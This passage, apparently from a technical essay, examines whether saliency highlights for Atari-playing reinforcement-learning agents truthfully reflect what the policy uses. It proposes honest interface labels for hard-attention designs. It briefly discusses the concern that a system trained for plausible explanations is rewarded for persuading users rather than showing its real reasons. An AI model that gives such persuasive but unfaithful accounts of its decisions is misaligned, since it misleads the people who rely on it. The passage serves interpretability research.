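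The score was lower in BattleZone because the annotations didn't include the crosshair, which most participants considered important, along with the radar and the enemy. The agent's highlights covered only the other two objects. Training required the highlights to follow the annotators' list, so the score reflects how well that list agreed with the participants' opinions. None of the questions tested whether people could predict what the agent would do.

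A highlight that follows the list may still leave out something the agent uses. In Pong, 68% of participants thought the blur-based map focused on the score display, though only 11% considered the display important. Just 7% thought Concept-PPO's highlights focused on it. Either the guided agent doesn't depend on the display, or it does and the highlights no longer show it. Both are possible because the network mixes information between patches before it applies its mask, so a highlighted patch on the ball can contain information from a masked patch on the score display.

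Ji and colleagues prove a property they call fidelity. If the weight of one concept falls while the others stay the same, the policy's action probabilities can't move closer to those that this concept would produce alone. This property connects the concept weights to the action, but it doesn't show that the information under the label "ball" came only from the ball's pixels.

Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to making highlights plausible as a goal in itself. People who use an explanation want to understand the decision, including when it is wrong, but a system trained for plausibility is rewarded for persuading them. The objection is strongest when training changes only the highlights. If guidance also makes the policy depend on the objects it highlights, the human partner gets an agent that is easier to understand and highlights that describe it more faithfully. For a hard-attention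 agent, the intervention tests can distinguish these cases. If swapping the contents of the box changes the action more after guided training than before, the training has changed how the policy chooses actions as well as what it highlights.

### Wording for an interface

Phrases such as "the agent is looking here" or "the agent noticed the bomb" invite most of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg list. A truthful label has to match the design of the policy, as in these examples:

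| Design | Label beside the region |
|---|---|
| The selector reads the whole frame, and the action module receives only the crop | "The action network received new image data only from this box. Other parts of the screen may have affected where the box went." |
| The selector chooses before the frame arrives | "The agent placed this box before this frame appeared. It received no new image data from outside the box." |
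| The controller receives only positions, as in AttentionAgent | "The controller received the positions of these patches, not the pictures inside them." |
| The action module receives features from a wider area | "The action network used information from the box and the shaded area around it." |

If the policy has a memory, each label needs a second sentence, "Earlier frames may also have affected this move." If the glimpse includes blurred outer patches, the interface should draw those too, or the second label will be false.

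The interface could also show the action probabilities, such as "Right 80%, left 10%, fire 5%, wait 5%", to help a partner decide whether to step in. The network already computes these. They show how strongly the policy prefers its action, but not whether the action is good.

A label can mention the bomb as a cause only after a test that replaces the picture in region 10 with several bomb-free ones. If the average probability of moving right fell from 80% to 30%, the interface could truthfully display "Without the bomb in this box, the agent would have been less likely to move right (30% instead of 80%)". The label should say "in this box" and not "on the screen" because the test doesn't show why the selector chose region 10.
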